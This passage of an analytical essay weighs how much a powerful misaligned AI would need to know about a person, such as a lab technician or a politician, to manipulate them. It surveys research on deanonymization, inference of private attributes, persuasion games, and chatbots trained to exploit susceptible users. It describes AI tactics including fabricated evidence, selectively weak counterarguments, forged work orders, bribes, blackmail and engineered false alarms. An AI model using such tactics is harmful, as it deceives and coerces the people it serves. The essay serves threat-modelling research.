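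The figure shows that understanding people in general hasn't yet solved the problem of getting them to reply. It doesn't show that the chatbots were unpersuasive once people were listening, and an hour is a long time to spend on a political text message. The technician has to read her work messages, so she is easier to reach than a voter, but only if the system can write to her through a channel she uses for work.

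### Trust in a useful adviser

Both problems shrink if she is already using the system and has good reason to listen to it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should picture a persuasive AI as an adviser who is nearly always right, rather than as a salesman with a clever pitch. It is in a person's interest to believe such an adviser, so when it finally lies, the person trusts the lie as much as everything else it says.

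The post's example is a busy politician whose AI tries to make him distrust a longtime human adviser. The AI has a strong record. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI presents evidence that the adviser is working against him. Some of the evidence reaches him through his staff, a think tank and letters from constituents, but the AI has influenced or fabricated much of it. When he asks for the opposing case, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

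A little probability theory shows why a good record is so powerful. Let p be the listener's belief that a claim is true before the adviser speaks, and let r be the adviser's reliability, meaning the chance that it gets a question of this kind right. If the adviser then asserts the claim, the listener's belief should become:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

The table gives the result for some invented values.

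| Belief beforehand | Adviser right 60% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 68% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.9% | 9% |

If an adviser who is right 95% of the time asserts a claim that a listener gives a 10% chance, the listener should come to think it probable. The calculation doesn't require the adviser to know what the listener is like or to have a special talent for rhetoric. The table also fits the post's limit on its own argument, which predicts that a powerful AI will persuade most people of slightly crazy things, such as that a trusted colleague is disloyal, but not that one plus one is three.

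The starting belief, however, can depend heavily on local knowledge. A politician who barely knows his human adviser might put the chance of disloyalty at 10%, while one who has worked with him for twenty years might put it at 1%. The same accusation from an AI would raise the first politician's estimate to 68% and the second's to 16%. An AI that didn't know about those twenty years might not realise that its accusation would fail.

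The calculation also assumes that the adviser is as reliable on this question as on others. A patient liar exploits that assumption by being right about many small things and lying about one that matters. People who deal with human experts have some experience with this problem. A politician may trust a general's account of a battle but discount the general's request for a larger budget, because he knows what generals want. Experts with excellent records often influence decisions without controlling them.

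The post's reply is that this kind of caution puts officials at a disadvantage. If AI advisers become better than any human ones, officials who check everything will work more slowly than rivals who don't, and competition will favour trust. Checking also becomes harder when the same AI chooses and summarises what the official reads. These concerns are reasonable for a politician who depends on an AI for most of his information, but they apply less to someone who can settle the matter by asking a colleague.

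In the technician's case, the argument changes who is asking. She has little reason to believe a message from an unknown system with no track record. If the request comes from the scheduling software that has organised her work correctly for three years, she will probably run the sample without thinking of it as persuasion. Her history with the software makes the difference, and that history has little to do with how well the software understands people in general.

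The post only partly supports the view that general knowledge is enough. Nearly everyone comes to trust a reliable source, and an adviser can earn that trust without tailoring anything to the individual. But the post predicts that AIs "will know a lot about you", including what kinds of evidence have convinced you before, and will frame their claims accordingly. An assistant that has given the technician good advice for three years has probably been reading her messages for most of that time.

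## The case that the particular knowledge is easy to get

The third position is that the technician's response does depend on particular facts about her, but that a capable system would soon learn them and could do so without giving itself away.

The system could learn about her from what she has published, what her ordinary writing implies, what she says in conversation, and what an AI assistant she already uses has stored about her. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, list the ability to ask users questions and store the answers as one reason language models might become unusually persuasive. These sources provide quite different information, and some of what a manipulator would want to know may not be in any of them.

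### What she has made public

If the system knows the technician's name and employer, it can probably find a professional profile with her job title and qualifications. People tend to write more candidly under pseudonyms, and they usually assume that nobody will bother to identify them.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

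The team also matched Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles on a larger scale. When they tuned the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the true pairs, while an older method that didn't use language models found 0.1%. But when they tried to link Reddit users' accounts across film forums, the system found only 2.8%. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who share their LinkedIn page on a forum probably don't care much about anonymity, so most pseudonymous accounts should be harder to identify.

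The system would therefore learn from public posts about the technician's career, interests and the opinions she is happy to share with strangers. If she thinks her supervisor took credit for her work, she probably hasn't said so under her own name.

### What her ordinary writing implies

People also reveal things they never state. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

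Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the comments and recorded whatever they could tell about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%). The team estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers. After a commercial tool removed identifying details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

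These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and they used their own reading of the profiles as the answer key. They also scored the models only on the 1,066 answers they felt at least "quite certain" about. The experiment therefore shows that a model can cheaply find what a careful human reader would find, but not that it can work out details that such a reader would be unsure of.

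More recent research deals with much longer histories. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts and records which post each fact came from. They compared it with the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, running both on GPT-4o. Across eight attributes of synthetic users, the new system was 86.7% accurate and the older method was 88.7% accurate. The researchers also tested 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments between them, but could test only age and sex. The older method scored 92.1%, even though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it, and the new system scored 84.6%.

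The posts GraphProfiler cites for its inferences are more relevant to the technician than its accuracy. For the real users, the posts cited for an inference typically made up about 3% of the person's history, and the attribute could be recovered from those posts alone about half the time. A handful of careless comments may therefore give the technician away even if she has been discreet in hundreds of others.

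But her age and income are of limited use to a manipulator. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) covers more intimate material. A model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Of the attributes it frequently tried to infer, it did worst on how often the person gets social or emotional support, where 39.6% of its first guesses were correct. It would be very useful to the system to know something similar about the technician, whether she has anyone to turn to if a request makes her uneasy.

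### What an interview adds

A long interview reveals more about a person than scattered comments do, and Park and colleagues measured how much more in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would.

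People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. The researchers divided the model's agreement with each person by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers:

normalized accuracy = (model's match with the person) / (person's match with themselves)

On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model matched about 69% of participants' answers, and participants matched about 81% of their own when they retook it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85. A model given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political outlook reached about 0.71.

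The interview therefore closed roughly half of the gap between how well the basic facts predicted people and how well people predicted themselves. This gives some support both to the view that particular knowledge matters and to the view that general knowledge already provides most of the predictive accuracy. In economic games, where participants made choices about money, the interview gave no clear advantage over the basic facts. A system that can predict the technician's questionnaire answers may therefore not be able to predict whether she would break a rule.

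She is also unlikely to spend two hours telling an unknown system her life story. The participants had agreed to do this and were paid.

### Learning by talking to her

The system could try to learn what it needs in a shorter, less obvious way. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to work out the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal this information. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than GPT-4's imitation of them.

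*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called MindGames to test more directly whether a persuader can find out what it needs to know about someone and then use it. The game is designed so that no single message works on every target. The persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, such as the safety of AI models and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

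To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others. If it says nothing, the target sticks with its first choice, and if it reveals everything, the target picks a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other it has to ask.

A persuader that reveals *n* facts at random wins with probability:

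P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, when *n* = 6, so a persuader can't win often by guessing.

The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and chose strictly according to its values. OpenAI's o1-preview model was poor at finding out what the target valued but very good at using that knowledge when it was given. When the values were hidden, o1-preview won 18% of games and human persuaders won 29%. When the persuader could see the values, o1-preview won 78% and humans won 22%.

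Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and added human targets. Some of these people played a role with values the researchers assigned, while others kept their own values. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | o3, values hidden | o3, values shown | Humans, values hidden | Humans, values shown |
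|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask for information. Against people with assigned values, it won about half its games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted.

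One explanation is that o3 didn't need to ask, because people volunteer information that the program didn't volunteer. This would support the third position, since a persuader would get the particular facts without trying. Moore and colleagues did find that human targets were more forthcoming. But they also calculated how the program would have responded to the facts that o3 revealed in the games with people, and it would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time. So o3 mostly didn't use what it learned from people to pick the right facts to reveal.

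So o3 must have won largely in other ways. People may have responded to its framing and the number of arguments it made. They may also have gone along with it when agreeing left them no worse off, whereas the program always kept its first choice when two options were equally good. The human targets almost never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made. In all these cases, o3's success without asking questions supports the second position, that general knowledge is enough, more than the third. It is also weak evidence about the technician, because she could lose a job by agreeing.

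The bottom row of the table fits the third position better. When people had their own values, o3 won 94% of games if it could see their survey answers and 43% if it couldn't, so the particular facts apparently helped and o3 failed to get them by itself. But those figures come from 18 and 23 games. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because people's first choices didn't fit their stated or assigned values, and the difference isn't statistically significant under looser exclusion rules.

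We can't rely on future systems sharing o3's failure to ask. Asking someone what she cares about isn't hard, and training can teach a model to notice differences between people even when nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users. Most users reacted badly to manipulation, but a few rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

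Someone who tested such a chatbot on ordinary users would see nothing wrong, so the system might not give itself away. But the susceptible simulated users were fairly easy to identify, because their susceptibility showed in the text of the conversation. Identifying susceptible people is also simpler than finding out what would move one technician who isn't obviously susceptible to anything.

### An assistant that already knows her

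If the technician already uses the system as her assistant, it can learn about her without asking anything unusual. Many assistants now keep facts from earlier conversations and draw on connected applications such as email and calendars.

Stored facts also allow further inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a model can make a reasonable guess at both. The researchers built a tool that drew such inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences and judged 77.2% accurate. One woman was startled that the tool had inferred she might be socially isolated.

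That is much closer to what a manipulator would want than an age or an income. But the accuracy figure isn't a general one, because participants chose half of the inferences and the tool selected the rest for how sensitive the inferences were.

A system that isn't her assistant might still learn something about her by writing to the assistant. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants the invented life histories of ten people, each with records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals, and a separate model guessed the sensitive fact from only the message and the reply. For instance, an assistant that asks a hotel for a fridge for medical supplies reveals something about its user's health.

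When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but in 25.2% of cases the reader could guess it within three tries from at least one of five replies. That figure is what remains after subtracting the rate at which the reader guessed correctly when the assistant had no sensitive records. The messages in the experiment weren't designed to extract anything, but a manipulator could design messages that were.

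Access to her work account would reveal more about her situation than about her character. It might show who has to sign for a shipment, when her supervisor is away and whose requests she answers first. Organisations tend to record many of these facts.

Her loyalties are harder to read from an account. In the interviews for *AI and My Values* (2026), 8 of 20 people thought that reading all of a stranger's private messages would let them know that person quite well, though one of them said they would miss body language and tone. Messages can also mislead about who matters to her, because if the person she trusts most is the colleague at the next bench, they may hardly ever write to each other.

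### Wrong facts and missing traces

One objection is that many inferred facts are wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list facts about people from their chatbot conversations and asked human annotators to check them. The annotators rejected or doubted a considerably larger share of the facts when the conversations were real than when they were synthetic, which is a reason to distrust high scores on invented users. Just over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations. For instance, the model might conclude from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In other cases, it mistook the content of a task for facts about the user, such as the work experience in a made-up cover letter.

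How much such errors matter depends on what the system could do instead. In the earlier invented example, the right appeal for a technician's type succeeded 70% of the time on average, the wrong one 5% and a plain work order 50%. Suppose the system guesses the technician's type correctly with probability *q* and always acts on its guess. Its chance of success is then:

0.70q + 0.05(1 − q)

Acting on personal guesses would beat sending everyone the work order, which succeeds 50% of the time, only if *q*, the share of guesses that are right, is above about 69%. At 77%, roughly the accuracy that Monteiro's participants reported for a quite different set of inferences, the system would succeed only 55% of the time. At 90%, it would succeed 63.5% of the time. If no work order could cover the request, personal guesses would beat the best uninformed appeal once they were right about 58% of the time.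 Unreliable inferences are therefore most useful for unusual requests, which are also where the system most needs to know her.

Error rates can also fall. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag poorly supported facts and sent those back for revision. In a test on 250 facts, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. However, the annotators judged whether the conversation supported each fact, and the people the facts described never confirmed any of them.

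The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that the people who matter most may leave little record of themselves. Nearly all of these experiments began with people, real or invented, who had already written or said a lot. Zhang and colleagues started with 98,334 chatbot users and kept 16,573, partly because many of the others had written too little. Someone with access to dangerous materials may have been careful for years about what she puts in writing, and her employer may have trained her to be.

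However cautious she is, colleagues' emails and staff rotas may reveal some of what she leaves out. Her caution also protects her less if her job involves using the system. Engineers who supervise a powerful AI may work with it all day, so the people best placed to stop it could be among those it knows most about. But if the technician has never used the system, posts nothing and confides in her friends face to face, it would have to get most of what it needs from her directly, and she could choose not to reply.

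## The case that people are hard to manipulate whatever is known about them

There may be no message that would work on the technician. The arguments so far depend on there being one, and differ over how much a system would have to know to find it. If she is careful about whom she believes and has good reasons to refuse, she will still have those reasons even if the system has a complete file on her.

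This would limit how much personal data could help. Suppose 6% of technicians would break a serious safety rule if sent the message best suited to them, and the other 94% would refuse whatever anyone wrote. A system that sends everyone the same message might succeed with 2%, so knowing everything about every technician could add at most 4 percentage points. In the earlier example of resentful and loyal technicians, full knowledge added 20 points because most of them would respond to the right appeal. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the dispute is about which is closer to how real people respond.

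### How people check what they hear

Sceptics about AI persuasion rely heavily on *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), in which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people aren't gullible and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. He thinks a set of mental checks, which he calls open vigilance, usually keeps people from believing so much that they're easy to exploit or so little that they can't benefit from what others know.

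In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI and elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) list the main checks people apply to a message. People consider whether it fits what they already believe, whether good arguments support it, and whether its source is reliable and means well. The technician might know that nobody runs samples on that machine overnight, or notice that the message gives no reason for secrecy. Either could make her phone her supervisor.

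In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that dozens of experiments, perhaps hundreds, show people changing their minds in the expected direction when they get a good argument from an authority they trust. But he thinks people are, if anything, too hard to influence. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that they were good at telling true news from false and tended to err by doubting true stories rather than by believing false ones.

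Personal data could still help a persuader get past the technician's vigilance. She compares a message with her own beliefs and her view of the sender, so a persuader who knew both could write one that passed, which supports the case for local knowledge. Data is less useful when the obstacle is her interests. A system may learn that she would lose her job if caught, but knowing this doesn't make the loss any smaller.

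Vigilance can also fail. *Book Review*, on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests but doubts that this makes successful deception rare. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who said he was a doctor, was late for an urgent appointment and had left his wallet at home. The man gave Mercier a business card so that he could get his money back, but nobody answered the number on it. The stranger apparently knew nothing about Mercier. He had a plausible story and asked for little, much like a system that sends the technician an ordinary work order.

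### Campaigns that persuade almost nobody

American election campaigns are a hard test of the sceptical view, since they have professional staff, a lot of money and files on millions of voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Real campaigns chose which voters to target and what to say to them, and most of the experiments randomly assigned those voters to be contacted or to serve as a comparison group.

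In the existing experiments, campaign contact in the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is therefore that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, in 2015 and 2016, tested door-to-door canvassing by the organisation Working America. The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it, so they were using something they had just learned about that voter. This tailored canvassing made little difference. When Kalla and Broockman pooled these results with earlier research on visits and phone calls in the last two months before an election, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points (−0.50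 to 1.66).

The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. Across experiments on ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy directly, campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman think campaigns have more effect in primaries and ballot measures because voters have no party label to go by. In a general election, most people know which party they prefer and have already heard the arguments they care about.

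Timing also mattered. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points when researchers measured it soon afterwards. They could no longer detect an effect among the same voters by election day, and they found no detectable effect when canvassers repeated the programme close to the election. AI persuasion experiments are much more like the first Ohio measurement than the later ones, because they usually measure opinions straight after a conversation in which nobody argues the other side.

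The exceptions depended on unusually good information. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who agreed with it. Many of them didn't realise that the sitting senator did not consistently share their view. The group's letters telling them so moved votes by about 4 points. In North Carolina in 2016, a flyer about the governor seemed to win over black voters and put off white ones, which the canvassers learned only by running an experiment.

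Working America also used its early experiments to decide whom to visit later. In a short summary, *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. They warn in the full paper that these exceptions could be flukes, and that some rest on weaker methods than a randomised experiment. If these exceptions are real, data about individuals or groups can matter a good deal even when the average effect is near zero.

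How far this evidence applies to the technician depends on the request. If she has never thought about whether to run an extra sample for a stranger, she has no settled answer and is more like a voter in a primary. If the request is to release a dangerous sample, her training has probably given her a firm answer, and she is more like a loyal partisan in a general election. Most of the experiments also measured the effect of a single contact, whereas a system could write to her every day, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many small effects might add up.

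### Why AI didn't transform the 2024 elections

Simon and Altay examined campaigns' use of generative AI and conclude that it influenced the 2024 elections far less than ordinary politics did, although many commentators had predicted that it would upend them. They cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only a tiny effect. This is some evidence against the idea that repetition would succeed where one contact fails, although an advertisement, unlike a superintelligence, can't reply to the person it targets.

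Part of their explanation is that a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and AI makes messages easier to write but doesn't help them get people's attention. Personalization can also backfire, because people often notice and dislike messages that are tailored too closely. The technician might well be alarmed if a stranger wrote to her about the promotion she missed last spring.

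A third argument concerns people who grow close to an AI companion. Simon and Altay point out that long-term romantic partners rarely convert each other politically. Couples tend to agree because people choose partners who already share their views. Partners know each other better than almost anyone else does, and they have years to talk. If this gives them little influence over each other's politics, it isn't obvious why a chatbot with the same knowledge would have more.

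The comparison works well for political opinions but doesn't extend far beyond them. Partners influence where each other lives and how each other spends money, and most aren't trying to change each other's votes. Asking someone to run a sample is more like asking for a favour than trying to change their politics, and people often do favours for their partners.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* is about elections in democracies, where rival campaigns and news organisations compete for the same voters. A private message to an employee faces no such competition unless she tells someone about it. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news. This distrust may weaken as a source of resistance, because they expect AI systems to benefit from the trust that people give to experts as the systems become more accurate.

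### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Another reason to doubt superhuman persuasion is that the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what skill can achieve. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because a careful beginner already plays it perfectly. Chess leaves much more room for skill, and computers now play it better than any human. Sceptics think persuasion may leave little. They point out that, past a fairly modest standard, a salesperson's success seems to depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Famous politicians usually rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, and hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. People also become suspicious of attempts to persuade them, and adapt.

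There may also be an evolutionary reason that persuasion has a low ceiling. Persuading others, unlike proving theorems, has helped people survive and have children for a very long time, so evolution may already have made humans quite good at it. It would have made them good at resisting persuasion for the same reason.

The reply is that some people are much more persuasive than others, and that even the most charismatic cult leader or politician persuades only some listeners. A system that could imitate every such persuader, and choose the right one for each listener, might persuade more people than any human ever has. But to choose the right one for the technician, the system would need particular facts about her.

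The AI's lead over human experts in the 2026 contest is fairly direct evidence that persuasion can exceed the level of the best humans, although the lead apparently came from supplying more information, not from deeper skill. The petition and donation experiments also weaken the claim that a chatbot can change only what people say on a questionnaire. Chen, Kalla and Le's comparison with campaign advertisements is evidence against the view that AI adds nothing to existing methods.

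Those experiments didn't test other sceptical claims. The participants were willing listeners with almost nothing to lose, and nobody tried to change their vote in the last weeks of a general election, so the experiments don't contradict Kalla and Broockman's main result. The AI's effect faded over several months, much as the effect of the early canvassing in Ohio did.

### Why a modest edge might be enough

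Even if persuasion has a low ceiling, a system might not need to be much more persuasive than humans to gain power. Human leaders have taken over countries by persuading supporters and exploiting crises, even though they couldn't persuade everyone they met. A system with slightly better skills could wait for a suitable crisis and support several ambitious people at once. However, most people who tried to take power this way failed and were forgotten, and societies learn to resist methods that have worked before.

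A small persuasive edge can matter much more when a group votes than when one person decides. If persuasion raises a single technician's chance of agreeing from 45% to 55%, the chance of success rises by only those 10 points. Now suppose a nine-person board decides by majority, with each member voting independently. The same change in each member's chance of voting for a proposal raises its chance of passing from about 38% to about 62%. In an assembly of 101 members, it raises the chance from about 16% to about 84%. Real members influence each other, which makes the result less predictable, but the example shows how a 10-point edge can nearly decide a vote.

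An average effect of one voter in 800 also doesn't rule out people who resist much less than others. Simon and Altay describe intense attachments to chatbots as outliers so far, though they expect more of them as use spreads and the systems improve. But Kalla and Broockman found no kind of voter who was reliably easier to persuade, and even independents were no more persuadable than partisans. A system might therefore have trouble telling in advance whether the technician is unusually easy to manipulate.

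In a draft paper, *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna rejects the prediction by another philosopher, Luciano Floridi, that AI will be "hyper-persuasive", because he agrees with Mercier that people are vigilant and thinks there may be a limit to how far anyone can persuade them. But he still worries about the quantity of AI-written argument and who controls it.

McKenna compares an AI system to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for any conclusion. People can't think of every relevant argument, so they rely on others to supply a fair selection. A company with enough computing power could produce arguments for its favoured side faster than everyone else combined. Even if each argument were respectable and readers judged each one sensibly, they would end up with a distorted picture of the debate.

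This danger could make the technician's vigilance less effective even if nobody tries to manipulate a particular person. She judges whether a message is plausible partly by comparing it with what she has heard elsewhere. If the system that wrote the message also wrote the safety briefing and the summary her supervisor forwarded, she could check the message carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

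### What counts as persuasion

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "persuasion". McKenna uses a standard one that excludes coercion, force and manipulation. Superhuman persuasion would then mean talking people into almost anything with arguments and charm, which many people find hard to believe. Others include anything a system might do to get its way, such as bribery, blackmail and lies, and some add drugs. Someone who finds superhuman persuasion absurd in the first sense may think it is obviously possible in the second.

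People also have different standards for how persuasive a system would have to be. A system that could persuade anyone of anything is much less likely than one that could persuade most people of many things, and an argument against the first does little to rule out the second.

The definition used here covers anything done by communicating, fair or unfair, so it includes a bribe or a threat sent by message but not a drug. These methods differ in how well the technician can guard against them by being cautious and in what the system would need to know to use them.

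| Method | What her caution can do | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | Test the reasons | The subject |
| Forged work order | Check with a colleague | How the laboratory issues orders |
| Bribe | Test whether the offer is real | Roughly what she would accept |
| Blackmail | Test whether the threat is real | A secret of hers |

Vigilance protects people from believing false things, but it protects them much less from a real bribe, because the technician can check the offer, find that it is genuine and accept it for that reason. Simon and Altay, who are sceptics themselves, note that campaigns urging people to stop smoking achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. If people respond to incentives more than to messages, a system with money to spend could have more influence over the technician than a brilliantly persuasive system without money.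 She might still refuse, but Mercier's argument gives no particular reason to expect her to.

How much personal data matters also depends on how persuasion is defined. If it means argument alone, and the technician has good reasons to refuse, the system gains little from knowing her well. But blackmail, which a broader definition would include, depends almost entirely on knowing something she wants to hide.

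## How much people differ in what persuades them

Personal data can help a system choose what to say to the technician only if different messages work on different people. If one message worked best on everyone, the system could find it by trying messages on other technicians, and personal data about this one wouldn't improve its choice.

People can also differ in how receptive they are. A technician who goes along with most requests will be easier to persuade than a stubborn colleague, whatever the system writes. This difference affects whom the system should approach, but not what it should say. Tailoring helps only when different people respond best to different messages, such as when one technician responds best to an appeal to safety and another to an appeal to friendship.

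### A model of tailoring

Suppose each message's effect on a person is the sum of two parts:

effect of message j on person i = m(j) + p(i, j)

Here m(j) is the message's average effect across everyone, and p(i, j) is the part peculiar to this person's response to this message.

The system has ten messages. Their average effects have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 percentage points, and the parts of their effects peculiar to each person have a standard deviation of 1 point. All are independent draws from normal distributions. The best of ten draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so sending everyone the message with the highest average effect gains about 1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points over a message picked at random.

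If it also knew every peculiar part, it could pick the message with the highest total for each person. The totals have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, so the gain is 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.4 points, less than half a point more than the best general message gains. But if the peculiar parts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard deviation of the totals rises to √(2² + 4²) = 4.47, and perfect tailoring gains about 6.9 points, more than twice as much as the best general message.

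These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the value of tailoring depends on how large the parts of a message's effect peculiar to each person are, compared with the differences between messages' average effects. Having more messages to choose from doesn't change that. With a hundred messages instead of ten, the best draw lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which raises every gain by the same 63%. A superintelligence would therefore benefit from being able to write many more messages than a human, even if it knew nothing about the recipient.

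Real data would reveal only part of what is peculiar to a person. If the data predict a share s of the variance in the peculiar parts, the gain is 1.54 × √(2² + 4²s) in the example where people differ a lot:

| Share of the peculiar variance that the data predict | Gain over a random message |
|---|---|
| 0% (best general message) | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 4.4 points |
| 50% | 5.3 points |
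| 100% | 6.9 points |

An experiment may find that tailoring adds little because people respond much alike, or because the data leave out what distinguishes them. Someone who thinks manipulation needs local knowledge can accept such a result, because they wouldn't expect the technician's age, party or personality score to reveal what would persuade her.

### People who need different amounts of evidence

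People may also differ in how sure they need to be before they act. A useful model here is Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) calls it perhaps the most basic model in the large literature on persuasion. A sender commits to a rule for releasing information. The receiver knows the rule, sees what it produces, updates his beliefs by the laws of probability and then decides what to do. The sender can't lie about the rule but can choose one that suits her.

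Suppose the system controls an alarm that warns technicians when the previous night's run was spoilt. The technicians all start out thinking there is a 30% chance that it was. The system wants them to repeat the run whether or not it was spoilt. Half of them will repeat it if they think the chance is at least 40%, and the other half need it to be at least 80%.

An alarm that rang only for spoilt runs would ring 30% of the time, and everyone would act on it. The system can do better by adding false alarms. For technicians who hear the alarm to believe there is a chance t that the run was spoilt, a fraction t of the alarms must be genuine, so the alarm can ring with probability 0.3/t.

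With t at 0.4, the alarm rings 75% of the time and persuades half the technicians, so the chance that a technician repeats the run is 37.5%. With t at 0.8, it rings 37.5% of the time and persuades all of them, so the chance is the same. No other single rule does better. If the system knew each technician's threshold, it could give her an alarm just convincing enough to persuade her. The easily convinced would then repeat the run 75% of the time and the cautious 37.5%, for an average of 56.25%.

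Knowing the thresholds is worth much less when they are close together:

| Thresholds | Best single alarm | Alarm fitted to each technician | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.606 | 0.061 |

In the second row, the best single alarm is the one that satisfies the more cautious half, because that half is so similar to the other that catering to it has little downside.

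A general method confirms that no other rule would beat these alarms. The sender can produce any spread of beliefs whose average equals the starting belief, and no others, as *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) explains. The method is to graph the chance of action at each belief, then draw the lowest concave curve (one with no dips) that never falls below the graph. The curve's height at the starting belief is the highest chance of action the sender can achieve. In the first example, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.8, passing through 0.5 at a belief of 0.4, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.375. Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed that the sender loses nothing by just recommending an action that the receiver will want to take, as *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) recounts.

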